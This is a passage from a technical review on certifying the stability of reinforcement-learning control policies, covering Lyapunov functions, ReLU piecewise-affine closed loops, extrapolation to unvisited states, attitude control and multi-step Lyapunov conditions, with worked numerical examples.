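The plain policy oscillated persistently on the real arm. The smoothed policies moved calmly but usually missed the 5 cm target, so the obstacle to certification was now largely an offset from the goal instead of a cycle around it. The smoothing penalty is also only an average over visited states, so it makes a steep slope at the goal less likely but doesn't rule it out.

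Less switching is valuable for equipment that wears out, even without a proof of stability. In *Higher-Order Action Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey (2026) reduced equipment switching in a building's heating and cooling system by 60 percent by penalizing the action's third derivative.

### A linear controller near the goal

The most direct remedy is to replace the policy near the goal with a linear quadratic regulator. In the example, using a = −10x within 0.1 of the goal brings the state from 0.05 to exactly zero in one step. V = x² then falls at every step from every starting state, so the combined controller has a certificate.

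The trained policy must bring the state into the region where the regulator takes over. If the switch in the example waited until the state was within 0.03 of the goal, a trajectory starting at 0.95 would never trigger it, because the state would keep jumping between 0.05 and −0.05. *Solving the swing-up and balance task for the Acrobot and Pendubot* (2023), which studies two kinds of double pendulum, therefore gives the policy a large bonus for reaching the regulator's region of attraction. *Learning global control of underactuated systems with Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same kind of handover for one of these pendulums. In simulation, its controller scored about 0.3, compared with less than 0.1 for a conventional baseline.

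Another option is to build the regulator into the network. In *Stochastic Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees for Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems*, Quartz, Zhou and colleagues (2024) report that standard algorithms bring the state near the goal but leave persistent oscillations around it. Their method estimates the linearized system from data collected near the goal, computes the regulator's gain, and penalizes any difference between that gain and the policy's slope. After training, it subtracts the policy's output at the goal from the policy. On four simulated systems, ordinary Soft Actor-Critic reached a small neighborhood of the goal and stayed there, but only the modified version converged to the goal.

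They also verified low-dimensional cases such as the pendulum with a quadratic Lyapunov function, but for the continuous-time system, assuming a small sampling time. Their convergence proof also mistakenly requires eigenvalues with negative real parts, which is the continuous-time condition. The example's unstable slope of −2 would satisfy it. The proof can be repaired because a discrete-time regulator keeps the eigenvalues below 1 in absolute value, and a close enough approximation preserves this.

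A penalty only brings the policy's slope close to the regulator's. The designs in *Neural Network Optimal Feedback Control with Guaranteed Local Stability* (2022) make the two slopes exactly equal, even if the network is poorly trained. *Joint Learning of Control Lyapunov Functions and Controllers via Stable-by-Design Surrogates* (2026) achieves the same with a linear controller plus a correction that shrinks at least as fast as the square of the distance to the goal. Both papers' guarantees are local and apply to continuous time, and none of these designs can be added to a finished policy without changing the controller.

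### When the cycle is the task

A walking robot is supposed to repeat its motion rather than converge to a single state. The useful property is therefore orbital stability, which means that the robot returns to its gait after a small disturbance.

Engineers can reduce this to the stability of a fixed point by recording the robot's state only once per stride, for instance whenever a particular foot touches the ground. The Poincaré return map is the function that takes each recorded state to the next. A steady gait is a fixed point of this map, and as *Learning Quadruped Walking from Seconds of Demonstration* (2026) explains, the gait is orbitally stable if the eigenvalues of the linearized map are all below 1 in absolute value. *HALO* (2026) applies return maps to policies trained by reinforcement learning for a hopping robot and a humanoid. It learns a simplified model of each map and uses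 that model to estimate a region of attraction.

Lyapunov functions can be adapted in the same way. For a circular cycle of radius R, the function (r − R)² is the squared distance from the circle. If it decreases over time at every nearby point off the circle, the motion converges to the circle. *Learning to Move in Rhythm* (2025) uses a function of this kind to prove orbital stability for motion policies whose design already contains the cycle.

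This would not be enough to certify the walkers that Young and Pugeault measured, which had positive Lyapunov exponents. Trajectories near an orbitally stable gait do not keep separating exponentially, so a positive exponent suggests that the walker never settles into a regular gait.

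## What do ReLU networks and action limits do to the dynamics near the goal?

The cycling loop x+ = x − 0.1 clip(30x, −1, 1) has three straight pieces. The goal lies inside the middle one, which has a slope of −2, so the goal is unstable. A ReLU network produces the same kind of loop with many more pieces, and if two of them meet at the goal, no single slope describes the motion there.

### Flat pieces and their boundaries

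As long as no ReLU unit switches on or off, the network's output is a linear function of the state plus a constant. The states that share one pattern of active units form a region with flat sides, and the output does not jump at the boundaries between regions.

Clipping the action preserves this structure, because the clip function is itself a combination of two ReLUs:

clip(z, −1, 1) = −1 + ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z − 1)

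It adds boundaries where the action reaches a limit. For a linear system x+ = Ax + Bu, the closed loop is then piecewise affine. Drgoňa, Tuor and Vrabie (2022), in *Learning Constrained Adaptive Differentiable Predictive Control Policies with Guarantees*, write it as

x+ = (A + BHᵢ)x + Bbᵢ for x in region i

where Hᵢ and bᵢ are the network's slope and constant in that region. If the system is nonlinear, like a pendulum, the pieces of the closed loop are curved but still meet at the same boundaries. The pieces also curve if the policy limits its action with the smooth function tanh, as Soft Actor-Critic does.

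Most of the 2ⁿ possible activation patterns of n units never occur. In *Hyperlyve*, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) counted 734 regions for a lunar-lander policy with 128 units and about 6.4 million for a policy called Rejoin with 512 units. *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that the density of regions along the final policy's trajectories increases only moderately during training, although training might be expected to pack regions around frequently visited states, including the goal, for finer control.

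### When the goal lies inside one region

If the goal is a fixed point inside a region, the constant term there is zero, and the system follows the linear dynamics x+ = A₀x near the goal. The goal is then asymptotically stable exactly when the spectral radius of A₀ is below 1.

Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020) use this test in *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers*. One of their examples is a double integrator, a simple model of a force pushing a mass along a line. Its controller has three hidden layers of 10 units. Near the goal the spectral radius is 0.54, so the state converges. They apply the test only within a box that extends 0.0172 from the goal, while the state variables range from −5 to 5.

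The biases, the constants that units add to their weighted inputs, help determine how large a region around the goal the eigenvalue test covers. A first-layer unit with weights w and bias b switches at a distance |b|/‖w‖ from the goal. If that distance is 0.001, the test is still correct, but it describes the dynamics only within about 0.001 of the goal. Subtracting the policy's output at the goal doesn't enlarge this region, because it changes only the constant in the output layer and doesn't move any hidden unit's boundary.

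### When a boundary passes through the goal

Training is unlikely to put a boundary exactly at the goal by chance, but the design can put one there. Calafiore and El Ghaoui's basic theorem requires a network without biases, and in such a network every boundary passes through the goal. An action limit also puts a boundary there when the action that holds the system at the goal is at the limit, as with a valve that must be fully closed.

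Take the system x+ = x + u with the policy

u = −3 ReLU(x) + 1.4 ReLU(−x)

When x is positive, u = −3x and the next state is −2x. When x is negative, u = −1.4x and the next state is −0.4x. Starting from 1, the state runs through −2, 0.8, −1.6 and 0.64. Every two steps multiply the state by 0.8, and it never goes beyond twice its starting distance from the goal, so the goal is asymptotically stable.

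The usual numerical tests are misleading here. Automatic differentiation software normally sets the slope of a ReLU at zero to 0, which gives the closed loop a slope of 1, on the border between stable and unstable. A finite difference centered on the goal averages the slopes on either side and gives −1.2, which would mean that the goal is unstable.

The function V = x² also fails, because the state moves from x to −2x and V rises from 1 to 4 in the first step. No other continuous, symmetric V works either. It would need V(2x) < V(x) for every positive x, so it would increase along the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. But a continuous V must approach zero along that sequence. With one state variable, this rules out every quadratic centered at the goal.

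A different weight on each side solves the problem:

V(x) = x² for x ≥ 0
V(x) = 0.2x² for x < 0

From a positive state, V goes from x² to 0.2 · 4x² = 0.8x². From a negative state, it goes from 0.2x² to 0.16x². V therefore falls by 20 percent at every step. Any weight between 0.16 and 0.25 on the negative side would also make V fall at every step.

Rodriguez-Gil and Uribe (2026) study policies of this type in *Training Dynamics and Induced Preconditioning of ReLU Policy Gradient for Scalar LQR*. They show that for a system with one state variable, a ReLU policy with one hidden layer and no biases amounts to two gains, one for each side of the goal, and that its value function also has a separate weight on each side. With their quadratic cost, the best policy has equal gains, and they prove that training converges to it under certain conditions on the initial weights and step size. Unequal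 gains would then be a sign of incomplete training. Their analysis requires both closed-loop slopes to be below 1 in absolute value, which is sufficient for stability but, as the example shows, not necessary.

With two state variables, the opposite can happen, and a loop can be unstable although each piece is stable on its own:

x₁+ = x₂ + u
x₂+ = −0.9x₁
u = −1.8 ReLU(x₁) + 0.5 ReLU(−x₁)

Both pieces have a spectral radius of 0.95, but the system is unstable. The state (−1, −0.5) moves to (0, 0.9), then to (0.9, 0), and then to (−1.62, −0.81), which is 1.62 times the starting state. Because the policy has no biases, shrinking the starting state shrinks the whole trajectory by the same factor. The same growth therefore occurs from states arbitrarily close to the goal, so no Lyapunov function exists. An engineer who checked the eigenvalues on each side separately would have approved this policy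 and rejected the stable one in the previous example.

In *The stability of fixed points on switching manifolds of piecewise-smooth continuous maps*, Simpson (2016) shows that a fixed point on the boundary between two pieces of a map can be asymptotically stable even if both pieces expand areas. It can also be unstable even if almost every starting state converges to it. Simulations from random states would almost certainly miss this instability.

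*Chaotic attractors from border-collision bifurcations* (2019) considers the simplest nonlinear case, in which a single smooth boundary passes through the fixed point, and replaces the dynamics on each side with their linearization. If the fixed point is asymptotically stable for the resulting piecewise linear loop, it is also asymptotically stable for the original nonlinear one.

### Why the last stretch is numerically hard

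Even when the goal lies well inside a region, the decrease in V shrinks to zero near the goal, while fitting errors and solver tolerances do not, so close to the goal they can exceed the decrease. For a quadratic V, the decrease is proportional to the square of the distance from the goal, so making the error a hundred times smaller reduces the radius where this happens only tenfold.

Rounding alone can cause this problem. In the single-precision arithmetic common in machine learning, a number near 1 has a rounding error of up to about 0.00000006. In the halving system with V = x², if the program computes V by subtracting two network outputs near 1, rounding can hide the decrease in V within about 0.0003 of the goal.

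The double integrator has a similarly small margin. In the final check by Chen and colleagues, the smallest decrease in V was 0.0000007, at a state on the edge of the excluded box. That is about 1.3 percent of V's value there. Gurobi, the solver they used, accepts constraint violations of up to 0.000001 by default.

The usual remedy is to exclude a small ball around the goal, but this doesn't prove convergence to the goal unless a separate argument covers the inside of the ball. Chen and colleagues choose a box inside the goal's region and use the eigenvalue test there.

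In *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems*, Bechihi and Kapnopoulos (2025) instead build V so that they can prove by hand that it decreases near the goal. Their V is the squared difference between a network's output and its output at the goal, plus a quadratic term. They choose the quadratic term so that V as a whole matches a Lyapunov function of the linearized system near the goal. The remaining terms in V's rate of change shrink faster than the square of the distance to the goal, and a bound on them gives an explicit radius within which V must decrease. The solver dReal then checks the states outside a ball of radius 0.0001 around the goal.

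This construction requires the dynamics to be twice continuously differentiable near the goal, so it fails if a policy boundary passes through the goal. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos tested it on two polynomial systems without neural controllers.

A linear system with a ReLU policy is easier to certify near the goal if the goal is an exact fixed point. Close enough to the goal, the only boundaries between the policy's linear pieces are those that pass through the goal, so scaling the state by a positive factor s also scales its successor by s. If V scales by s², so does its change in one step. Proving that V falls everywhere on the surface of a small box around the goal therefore proves that it falls everywhere inside except at the goal. In the two-slope example, checking x = 1 and x = −1 is enough to prove that V falls at every state except the goal.

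### Certificates with different pieces

One way to extend the two-slope certificate to larger networks is to give V a separate quadratic in each region. With millions of regions this becomes impractical, and in discrete time the engineer also has to work out which regions the state can jump to. Chen and colleagues avoid listing the regions by making V a quadratic function of the state and its successor together:

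V(x) = zᵀPz, where z stacks x and F(x)

Because F has a different slope in each region, V automatically has a different formula in each region too, but P has only twice as many rows as there are state variables. For the two-slope loop, V = 0.8x² + F(x)² equals 4.8x² on the positive side and 0.96x² on the negative side. This is 4.8 times the certificate found by hand.

To find P, the learner tracks the set of matrices consistent with the counterexamples so far and proposes one near the center of that set. If the verifier rejects it, the new counterexample eliminates a large part of the set. The search is guaranteed to succeed in finitely many rounds if the set of valid matrices contains a small ball. If no matrices remain, no V of this form exists, which a failed neural search cannot show. But when no such V exists, the search may also run forever without establishing this.

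Chen and colleagues compared this family with ordinary quadratics on the double integrator and on a pendulum next to an elastic wall. For each system, they looked for the largest scaled copy of a reference region on which the search succeeded. With an ordinary quadratic, that copy was 89 percent of full size for the double integrator and 81 percent for the pendulum, and each search took about 10 seconds. With the piecewise version, the search succeeded at full size for both systems, but took 51 seconds for the double integrator and 124 for the pendulum.

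They also handled action limits by adding a final layer to the double integrator's controller. It replaces each action with the nearest one that respects the limits and keeps the next state inside the reference region. With this layer, they certified the entire reference region. The layer changes the controller, so an engineer who must keep a trained policy unchanged cannot use it.

These networks had only 30 or 40 hidden units. Chen and colleagues trained them to imitate model predictive control, which plans ahead at every step and guarantees stability in the double integrator example. They also reset the output bias so that the action at the goal was exactly zero. The experiments show that a piecewise V is useful, but they don't show how often a policy trained by reinforcement learning has one.

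### Tests that a stable policy can fail

Other mixed-integer methods compare the network with a controller known to be stable. Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, compute the largest difference between the two and prove stability if it is small enough. *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* (2021) applies a similar method to networks that approximate model predictive control.

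This suits imitation learning better than reinforcement learning, where training may produce a different but equally good strategy. In the two-slope example, the policy u = −x would bring the state to the goal in one step. For positive x, the trained policy's action differs from this by 2|x|, so the next state is twice as far from the goal as the current one. A test that requires the distance to shrink at every step would reject the policy even though it is stable.

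The contraction condition of Drgoňa and colleagues has the same weakness. It requires, in every region,

‖A + BHᵢ‖ + ‖Bbᵢ‖/‖x‖ < 1

The first term limits how much the linear part can stretch the state, and the second accounts for the constant. If the condition holds, the distance to the goal shrinks at every step, so it is a Lyapunov function. In the paper's double integrator example, simulated trajectories converge even though the distance grows in parts of the state space.

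Matrix-inequality tests also avoid listing regions, and more precise descriptions of the ReLU make them less conservative. *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (2024) derives all the quadratic inequalities that a layer of ReLUs satisfies, which exclude many functions that the sector description allows. But even with an exact description of the ReLU, a test cannot certify the two-slope loop if V is a single quadratic in x. *Discrete-Time Stability Analysis of ReLU Feedback Systems via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (2025) adds filters that store recent values, so the test uses more than the current state. The method so far covers only a single ReLU.

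### Listing the regions of the certificate

Hyperlyve, the program by Yarbrough and colleagues, lists the regions of the certificate V, which is a ReLU network, rather than those of the policy. It starts in one region, crosses each side into the neighboring region, and continues until it finds no new ones. Each deeper layer subdivides the regions of the layer before it. These subdivisions are independent, so many processors can work on them at once.

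Within a region V is flat, so its lowest value is at a corner, and checking the corners is enough to prove that V is positive. Hyperlyve works in continuous time, where V must fall along the direction of motion:

∇V · f(x) < 0

Here f(x) is the rate at which the state changes. The slope ∇V is constant within the region, so the verifier only has to bound f, whereas general-purpose tools have to bound V and f together.

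A V made of flat pieces must have a corner at the goal, because a flat piece cannot have its only minimum in its interior. This kind of certificate therefore needs boundaries that cross at the goal, although such boundaries complicate the analysis of a policy. The corner also helps numerically, because V is then proportional to the distance from the goal instead of its square. In the halving system at x = 0.001, |x| falls by 0.0005 in one step, while x² falls by only 0.00000075. Yarbrough and colleagues exclude a radius of 0.000001 around the goal, compared with about 0.0001, 0.01 and 0.1 for the three methods they tested against.

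Hyperlyve reportedly lists regions more than 150 times faster than competing tools. That figure compares it with the slower of two competitors on one aircraft collision-avoidance network, where Hyperlyve took 8 seconds and the competitors took 1,212 and 350 seconds. On three small networks, one of the competitors was faster than Hyperlyve. Hyperlyve's advantage is clearest on large networks. It was the only tool to finish the Rejoin policy within an hour, taking about 16 minutes, though in that test it only listed the regions and did not look for a certificate.

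Hyperlyve also certified a two-joint robot arm with four state variables and a neural controller with four layers of 64 units. Finding and proving V took 53 minutes, and none of the three other methods produced a usable certificate. When Yarbrough and colleagues gave the finished V to alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck, neither could verify it within an hour, while Hyperlyve verified it in 143 seconds. Yarbrough and colleagues also prove that checking a certificate of this kind is co-NP-complete, so this speed is not guaranteed for larger problems.

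The theorem behind Hyperlyve assumes that the closed-loop dynamics are continuously differentiable. A ReLU policy generally violates this assumption because its slope jumps at region boundaries. The neural controllers in these experiments all used tanh. The proof uses smoothness to rule out trajectories that circle along the boundaries of V's regions without V decreasing. If the verifier also proved the strict inequality on those boundaries, V would decrease along every trajectory for any continuous dynamics, so it may be possible to drop the smoothness assumption.

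Discrete time is harder to handle. One step can take the state into a region where V has a different slope, so the change in V depends on both regions. The check can then no longer assume a single slope, which is the simplification that makes Hyperlyve fast.

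## What does the policy do in states it never visited?

A well-trained policy spends most of its time at and near the goal, so training data is plentiful there. A certificate must also hold in the rest of the region, where there may be very little data.

### Where the training data lie

Training data come from the trajectories that the policy follows as it improves. For example, a policy might control a rigid body, whose position and orientation need six coordinates, and halve the distance to the goal at every step. From a distance of 2.75, the state comes within 0.1 of the goal after five steps, so 195 of the states in a 200-step episode lie within 0.1 of the goal. The ball of radius 0.1 makes up (0.1/2.75)⁶, or about two billionths, of the volume of the ball of radius 2.75. Only the other five states in each episode provide data about the rest of the larger ball.

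Uniform sampling, a common way to choose states for fitting V, has the opposite problem because it tests the policy mostly where training provided the least data. A million random points in the large ball would almost certainly all miss the small one, and about 47 percent would fall in the outermost tenth of the radius.

In *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control*, Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024) prove that a policy for a linear system can finish training with no response to some states it never visited. Their policy is u = Kx, with K initially zero, and the cost does not penalize control effort. Each training update changes K only in directions spanned by the states visited so far, so the trained policy still outputs zero for any state perpendicular to all the visited ones.

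Suppose every training episode starts at (1, 0) in the system x+ = x + u, which has two state variables. Training finds a policy that cancels the first variable in one step, which is the lowest possible cost. But the policy ignores the second variable, so every state on that variable's axis, such as (0, 1), is a fixed point. Some of these fixed points are arbitrarily close to the goal, so no Lyapunov function exists on any region around the goal.

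Some systems prevent this because their own dynamics carry the state into new directions. Razin and colleagues analyze a system that moves the state from each axis to the next. They compare the trained policy with one that does nothing in the unseen directions, measuring error as the squared distance from the goal after one step. For D state variables and episodes of H steps, the trained policy's error is at most 4(D − 1)²/(H + D)² times the other policy's. With five variables, this bound is 64 percent for 5-step episodes and 0.6 percent for 100-step episodes.

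Razin and colleagues also trained ReLU policies for a simulated pendulum and a quadcopter. Both policies worked almost perfectly from starting states lower than those used in training. Early training had already visited lower states, because an untrained policy lets the pendulum or quadcopter fall. They then deliberately trained policies that did well from the original starting states and badly from the new ones. Training performance therefore doesn't determine how a policy performs from other states, although ordinary training can find a policy that extrapolates well.

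### How a ReLU network extrapolates

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that any ray from the origin eventually enters a linear region of a ReLU network and stays there, so the network's output then changes linearly with distance. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) found that this happens almost immediately outside the training data, where straight lines fitted to the networks' outputs always had an R² above 0.99. It also proves that very wide two-layer networks extrapolate correctly if the target function is linear and the training data cover every direction.

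These networks learned from examples with known answers, which reinforcement learning doesn't have. The best policy for a nonlinear system is also rarely linear. Networks with smooth activation functions are harder to predict. A single GELU unit, a smooth relative of the ReLU, grows for large positive inputs and flattens for large negative ones, but *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports a GELU network whose output diverged on both sides.

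If the action has limits, any nonzero slope along the ray eventually brings the action to one of them. The sign of the slope decides which limit, and it may be the wrong one. Take x+ = x + u, with u limited to the range from −1 to 1, and the policy

u = −0.5x + ReLU(x − 1.2)

If training only visits states within 1 of the goal, nothing in the data distinguishes this policy from u = −0.5x, which reaches the goal from everywhere. But above 1.2 the action becomes 0.5x − 1.2, which is zero at x = 2.4, so the loop has a second fixed point there. Above 2.4 the action pushes the state away from the goal. From 4.4 onward the action stays at its limit, and the state moves outward by 1 at every step. No Lyapunov function V can certify a region that includes 2.4 or anything beyond it.

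### How one bad state shrinks the certified region

A much smaller fault can also remove most of a certified region. Consider a disc of radius 10 around the goal and the closed loop

x₁+ = 0.5x₁
x₂+ = 0.5x₂ + 1.5 max(0, 1 − 10(|x₁| + |x₂ − 3|))

This loop halves the state everywhere except in a small diamond around (0, 3), where the policy adds an upward push. A ReLU network can represent such a push exactly. The diamond has an area of 0.02, or 0.006 percent of the disc. At its center, halving gives 1.5 and the push adds 1.5, so (0, 3) is a fixed point. The only starting states in the disc that fail to reach the goal are (0, 3) and (0, 6), which moves to (0, 3) in one step.

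The function V = x₁² + x₂² falls at every state in the disc except the goal and (0, 3). But a level set that proves convergence must exclude (0, 3), where V = 9. Its radius must therefore be below 3, so it covers at most 9 percent of the disc's area. In six dimensions, a level set with the same ratio of radii would cover 0.07 percent of the volume.

Here most of the loss comes from the shape of V. The accumulated cost that Tariq and colleagues use is infinite at the two bad states and finite everywhere else in the disc, so its level sets can leave small holes around those two states and keep nearly everything else. But a network approximating it must learn two narrow spikes, and only about one uniform sample in 16,000 lands in the diamond.

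### Starting trained policies somewhere else

In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (2017), Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues trained policies on standard simulated robots. Their walker walked well from an upright start, but small disturbances made it fall, and it could not get up. The policies were linear or used fixed sine features, so the failure does not depend on ReLU units. Rajeswaran and colleagues attribute it to the benchmarks, which start every episode in nearly the same state. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) tested a throwing task by multiplying the initial state by a constant, and found that training on more random seeds improved the results.

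In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) trained TD3 policies for four simulated robots from a narrow range of starting joint angles and tested them on wider ranges, averaging over 10 runs. The two-legged walker scored 2,459 from its usual starts but only 199 when the starting angles covered half of each joint's range. Policies trained on that wider range scored 1,793, so much higher scores were possible from those starts. The "cheetah" was an exception, as its narrowly trained policies scored 2,118 on the full range, slightly more than the 2,002 scored by policies trained on that range. Reda and colleagues suggest that it settles into a stable posture after falling, so different starts soon lead to similar states.

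A policy can score low from a new starting state because no policy could succeed from there. In the system x+ = 2x + u with actions between −1 and 1, for example, no policy can bring the state back to 0 from x = 1 or beyond. Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, largely avoided this problem by taking starting states from the successful runs of other trained policies. They trained 160 policies with several algorithms on four simulated robots. Each policy took over from the others mid-run and failed if the robot fell. The table shows results for policies that took over from others trained with the same algorithm.

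| Robot | SAC, own runs | SAC, after takeover | PPO, own runs | PPO, after takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 0.9% | 38.0% | 3.9% | 81.6% |
| Walker | 0.8% | 26.9% | 0.0% | 70.1% |
| Hopper | 0.4% | 32.6% | 0.9% | 56.5% |
| Ant | 0.6% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 3.5% |

The policies kept their balance in different postures, and many could not correct a posture they had not learned. The four-legged ant, which rarely falls, was much less affected. Policies trained to withstand small errors in their observations also failed often, including in 77 percent of cases where one took over the humanoid from another. These results show that a policy can fail in states from which another policy continues easily. The failure rates do not measure a region of attraction, because these tasks reward running rather than settling at a goal.

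Newer algorithms have the same weakness. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Attitude Control During Atmospheric Re-Entry* (2026), Fabisch, Laux and colleagues trained policies with a recent algorithm, MR.Q, always starting the spacecraft from the same orientation. The policies beat a conventional controller from that orientation but generalized poorly when the researchers changed the starting angles by up to 10 degrees. Random actions during training had not provided enough variety. *A Pontryagin Method of Model-based Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Actor-Critic* (2026) reports that trajectories from an existing algorithm, MVE-DDPG, became erratic and diverged after a shift in the initial state.

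### Wider training or a smaller region

The obvious remedy is to train from more varied starts. When Rajeswaran and colleagues did this, their robots learned to get up after a fall. Fabisch and colleagues randomized the starting orientation together with the spacecraft's mass, inertia and flap response. Their three best policies completed 98 to 100 percent of 100 test flights, compared with 79 percent for the conventional controller. But their median error in the angle of attack was 0.10 to 0.12 degrees, about twice the conventional controller's 0.05. Wider training made the policies more reliable but not more accurate in ordinary flight. It can also make learning harder. When Reda and colleagues trained the walker on the full range of joint angles, it scored only 585 on that range.

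Training can also focus on difficult starting states. Lan and colleagues restarted some episodes from states that the policy had visited earlier in training. They chose the state with the lowest predicted return from five candidates, because low predictions tended to accompany failures. For SAC on the humanoid, this reduced the failure rate after takeover from 38.0 to 5.8 percent without additional simulation steps. But the policy still failed 25 percent of the time when it took over from the hardest group of policies.

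The starting states that matter may differ from the ones a designer considers difficult. *SafeExplorer* (2026) trains recovery policies from strongly randomized states, then uses them to rescue another policy that is still learning. The learning policy can put the robot in positions outside the range the designer chose, such as lying face down. In tests with a walker, a recovery policy's success from the states where it actually took over predicted how well it would work, but its training return did not.

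These remedies come too late for a policy that has already been trained, so the engineer can only choose a smaller region. Tariq and colleagues measure a region by the share of training start states it contains instead of by its volume. In the disc example, if all start states lie within 2 of the goal, a certified disc of radius 2.9 contains them all, although it covers only 8 percent of the original area. The proof no longer applies if a disturbance pushes the state out of the certified region. Fabisch and colleagues propose a supervisor that switches off the learned part near the edge of its validated region and leaves the conventional controller in control.

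### Rotations

For rotations, even perfect coverage cannot make the region of attraction include every state. In the simplest case, a body turning about one axis, a stabilizing policy must turn the body toward the goal from either side, so its action has opposite signs just to the left and right of the goal. If the action is continuous, it must also change sign somewhere along the long way around the circle, and the orientation where it is zero is a second fixed point.

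The same obstacle exists in three dimensions. *Quaternions and Attitude Representation* (2017) states the general theorem that no continuous policy depending only on the current state can stabilize a rotating body from every starting attitude. Tariq and colleagues derive their second fixed point from the Lefschetz theorem, which counts fixed points with signs. Gradually scaling the action to zero deforms the closed loop into a map that leaves every attitude in place. For rotations, this makes the signed count zero. An exponentially stable goal contributes +1, so at least one other fixed point must exist.

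This loss can be very small. *Quaternions and Attitude Representation* describes controllers that fail only when they start on a two-dimensional surface within the three-dimensional space of attitudes, which a random start would almost never hit. The theorem does not guarantee that a trained policy will fail from so few states, and a certified region must still exclude some neighborhood of those states.

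The way the attitude is represented in a policy's input can change the problem. If the input is an angle between −180 and 180 degrees, it jumps at 180 degrees, so a continuous network can produce a discontinuous policy. Halving the angle at each step then leads to the goal from every starting point, and the squared angle is a Lyapunov function on the whole circle. With small steps, however, measurement noise near 180 degrees can keep reversing the direction of the turn. Quaternions, which describe an attitude with four numbers, cause a different problem because q and −q represent the same attitude. A policy that treats only one of them as the goal can start almost at the right attitude and make nearly a full turn before it stops. The survey *Attitude Control of Rigid Bodies* (2022) describes hybrid controllers, which switch between several control laws, as the usual way around the obstruction.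 A single continuous network cannot switch in this way.

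## Which weaker guarantees can these policies meet?

A policy that stops 3 mm from its target, or alternates between two states near it, has no classical Lyapunov function centered on the target. Either behavior may be acceptable to an engineer, who can still prove a weaker but useful guarantee for it. For policies that do converge but make the candidate Lyapunov function V rise on the way, a milder relaxation changes the conditions on V and still proves asymptotic stability.

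### Decrease over several steps

A Lyapunov function must fall at every step, which is awkward for a pendulum that has to swing through the bottom to get upright. Ahmadi and Parrilo (2008), in *Non-monotonic Lyapunov functions for stability of discrete time nonlinear and switched systems*, require only an average decrease every few steps, so V may rise for a while. Long and colleagues apply a condition of this kind to trained policies. Write x₀ for the present state x, x₁ for F(x), x₂ for the state after that, and so on. For a chosen number of steps M, the condition is

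(1/M) Σ σᵢV(xᵢ) < V(x), with i running from 1 to M

at every state except the goal. The weights σᵢ are nonnegative and average at least 1. They may differ from state to state, and for trained policies a second network chooses them. V must still be zero at the goal and positive elsewhere.

Because the weighted average of the next M values of V is less than V(x), at least one of those values must be less than V(x). Repeating the argument from that later state gives a sequence of states, at most M steps apart, along which V decreases to zero. V may rise between these states, but F is continuous, so the few states that follow a state near the goal are also near the goal. The goal is therefore asymptotically stable, as with an ordinary Lyapunov function.

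Because it proves convergence, the condition still fails on any region that contains a second fixed point or a cycle, whatever the weights.

This weaker guarantee allows a trajectory to leave the level set V ≤ ρ for up to M − 1 steps before it returns, so the system could hit an obstacle just outside the set. With M = 2 and weights (0.4, 1.6), V can rise almost fivefold in one step, and if the first weight is zero, the condition doesn't limit that rise at all. Verification also takes longer, because the verifier has to bound M copies of the closed loop in sequence.

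For the system x+ = 2x + u, this relaxation, with weights of 1.54 and 0.46, lowered the certified bound on the discount factor from 0.809 to 0.623. Long and colleagues report that larger values of M bring the bound closer to the true threshold of 1/3. The improvement comes from the test rather than the certificate, because the value function already decreases at every step whenever this loop is stable.

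The theorem that gives the 0.623 figure also contains a sign error. It uses auxiliary matrices S₀, S₁ and S₂, which are plain numbers in this example, and one of its inequalities has −S₂ where the proof needs +S₂. As a result, a larger S₂ makes the theorem's conditions easier to satisfy. With weights (0, 2), S₀ = 0.1, S₁ = 1 and S₂ = 100, the printed theorem would certify every discount factor above 0.05, although the loop is unstable below 1/3. The loop is stable above 0.623, but the printed theorem does not prove it.

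### Converting a multi-step certificate into an ordinary one

If the weights are constant, a short formula turns V into an ordinary Lyapunov function. Suppose the weights average exactly 1. (If they average more, scaling them down only makes the condition easier to meet.) Let cᵢ be the sum of the weights after step i, divided by M, and define

W(x) = Σ cᵢV(xᵢ), with i running from 0 to M − 1

One step later, each xᵢ has become xᵢ₊₁. The value V(xᵢ) therefore has the coefficient cᵢ₋₁ in W(F(x)) and cᵢ in W(x), and the difference between the two is σᵢ/M. The present value V(x) appears only in W(x), where its coefficient c₀ is 1. Subtracting gives

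W(F(x)) − W(x) = (1/M) Σ σᵢV(xᵢ) − V(x)

which is negative by the multi-step condition. W is zero at the goal and at least as large as V everywhere, so it is a Lyapunov function. It also restores what the multi-step condition gave up. If that condition holds wherever V ≤ ρ, the set W ≤ ρ lies inside that region, and trajectories never leave it.

The two-slope loop, which maps x to −2x on the positive side and to −0.4x on the negative side, is a good test. V = x² can rise in one step, but two steps multiply it by 0.64, so the condition holds with weights (0, 2). Both coefficients are then 1, and

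W(x) = x² + F(x)²

equals 5x² on the positive side and 1.16x² on the negative side. It falls by 0.36x² at every step. This is also the form that Chen and colleagues used for piecewise affine systems.

Long and colleagues propose a different formula, V(x₀) + βV(x₁) + β²V(x₂) and so on up to step M − 1, for weights that all stay above some positive number. For M = 2 and weights (0.4, 1.6), their rule requires β to be below 0.2. The formula fails on a very simple loop with two state variables y and z:

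y+ = z
z+ = 0

With V = 4.9y² + z², V takes the values 1, 4.9 and 0 as the state moves from (0, 1) to (1, 0) and then to the goal. At (0, 1), the weighted average of the next two values is 0.98, which is below the current value of 1, and this condition also holds at all other states. But the proof's W starts below 1.98 and rises to 4.9. The proof wrongly drops the term (1/β − 1)(W − V), which is never negative, from the change in W. The coefficients cᵢ, which are 1 and 0.8 here, instead give a W that falls from 4.92 to 4.9.

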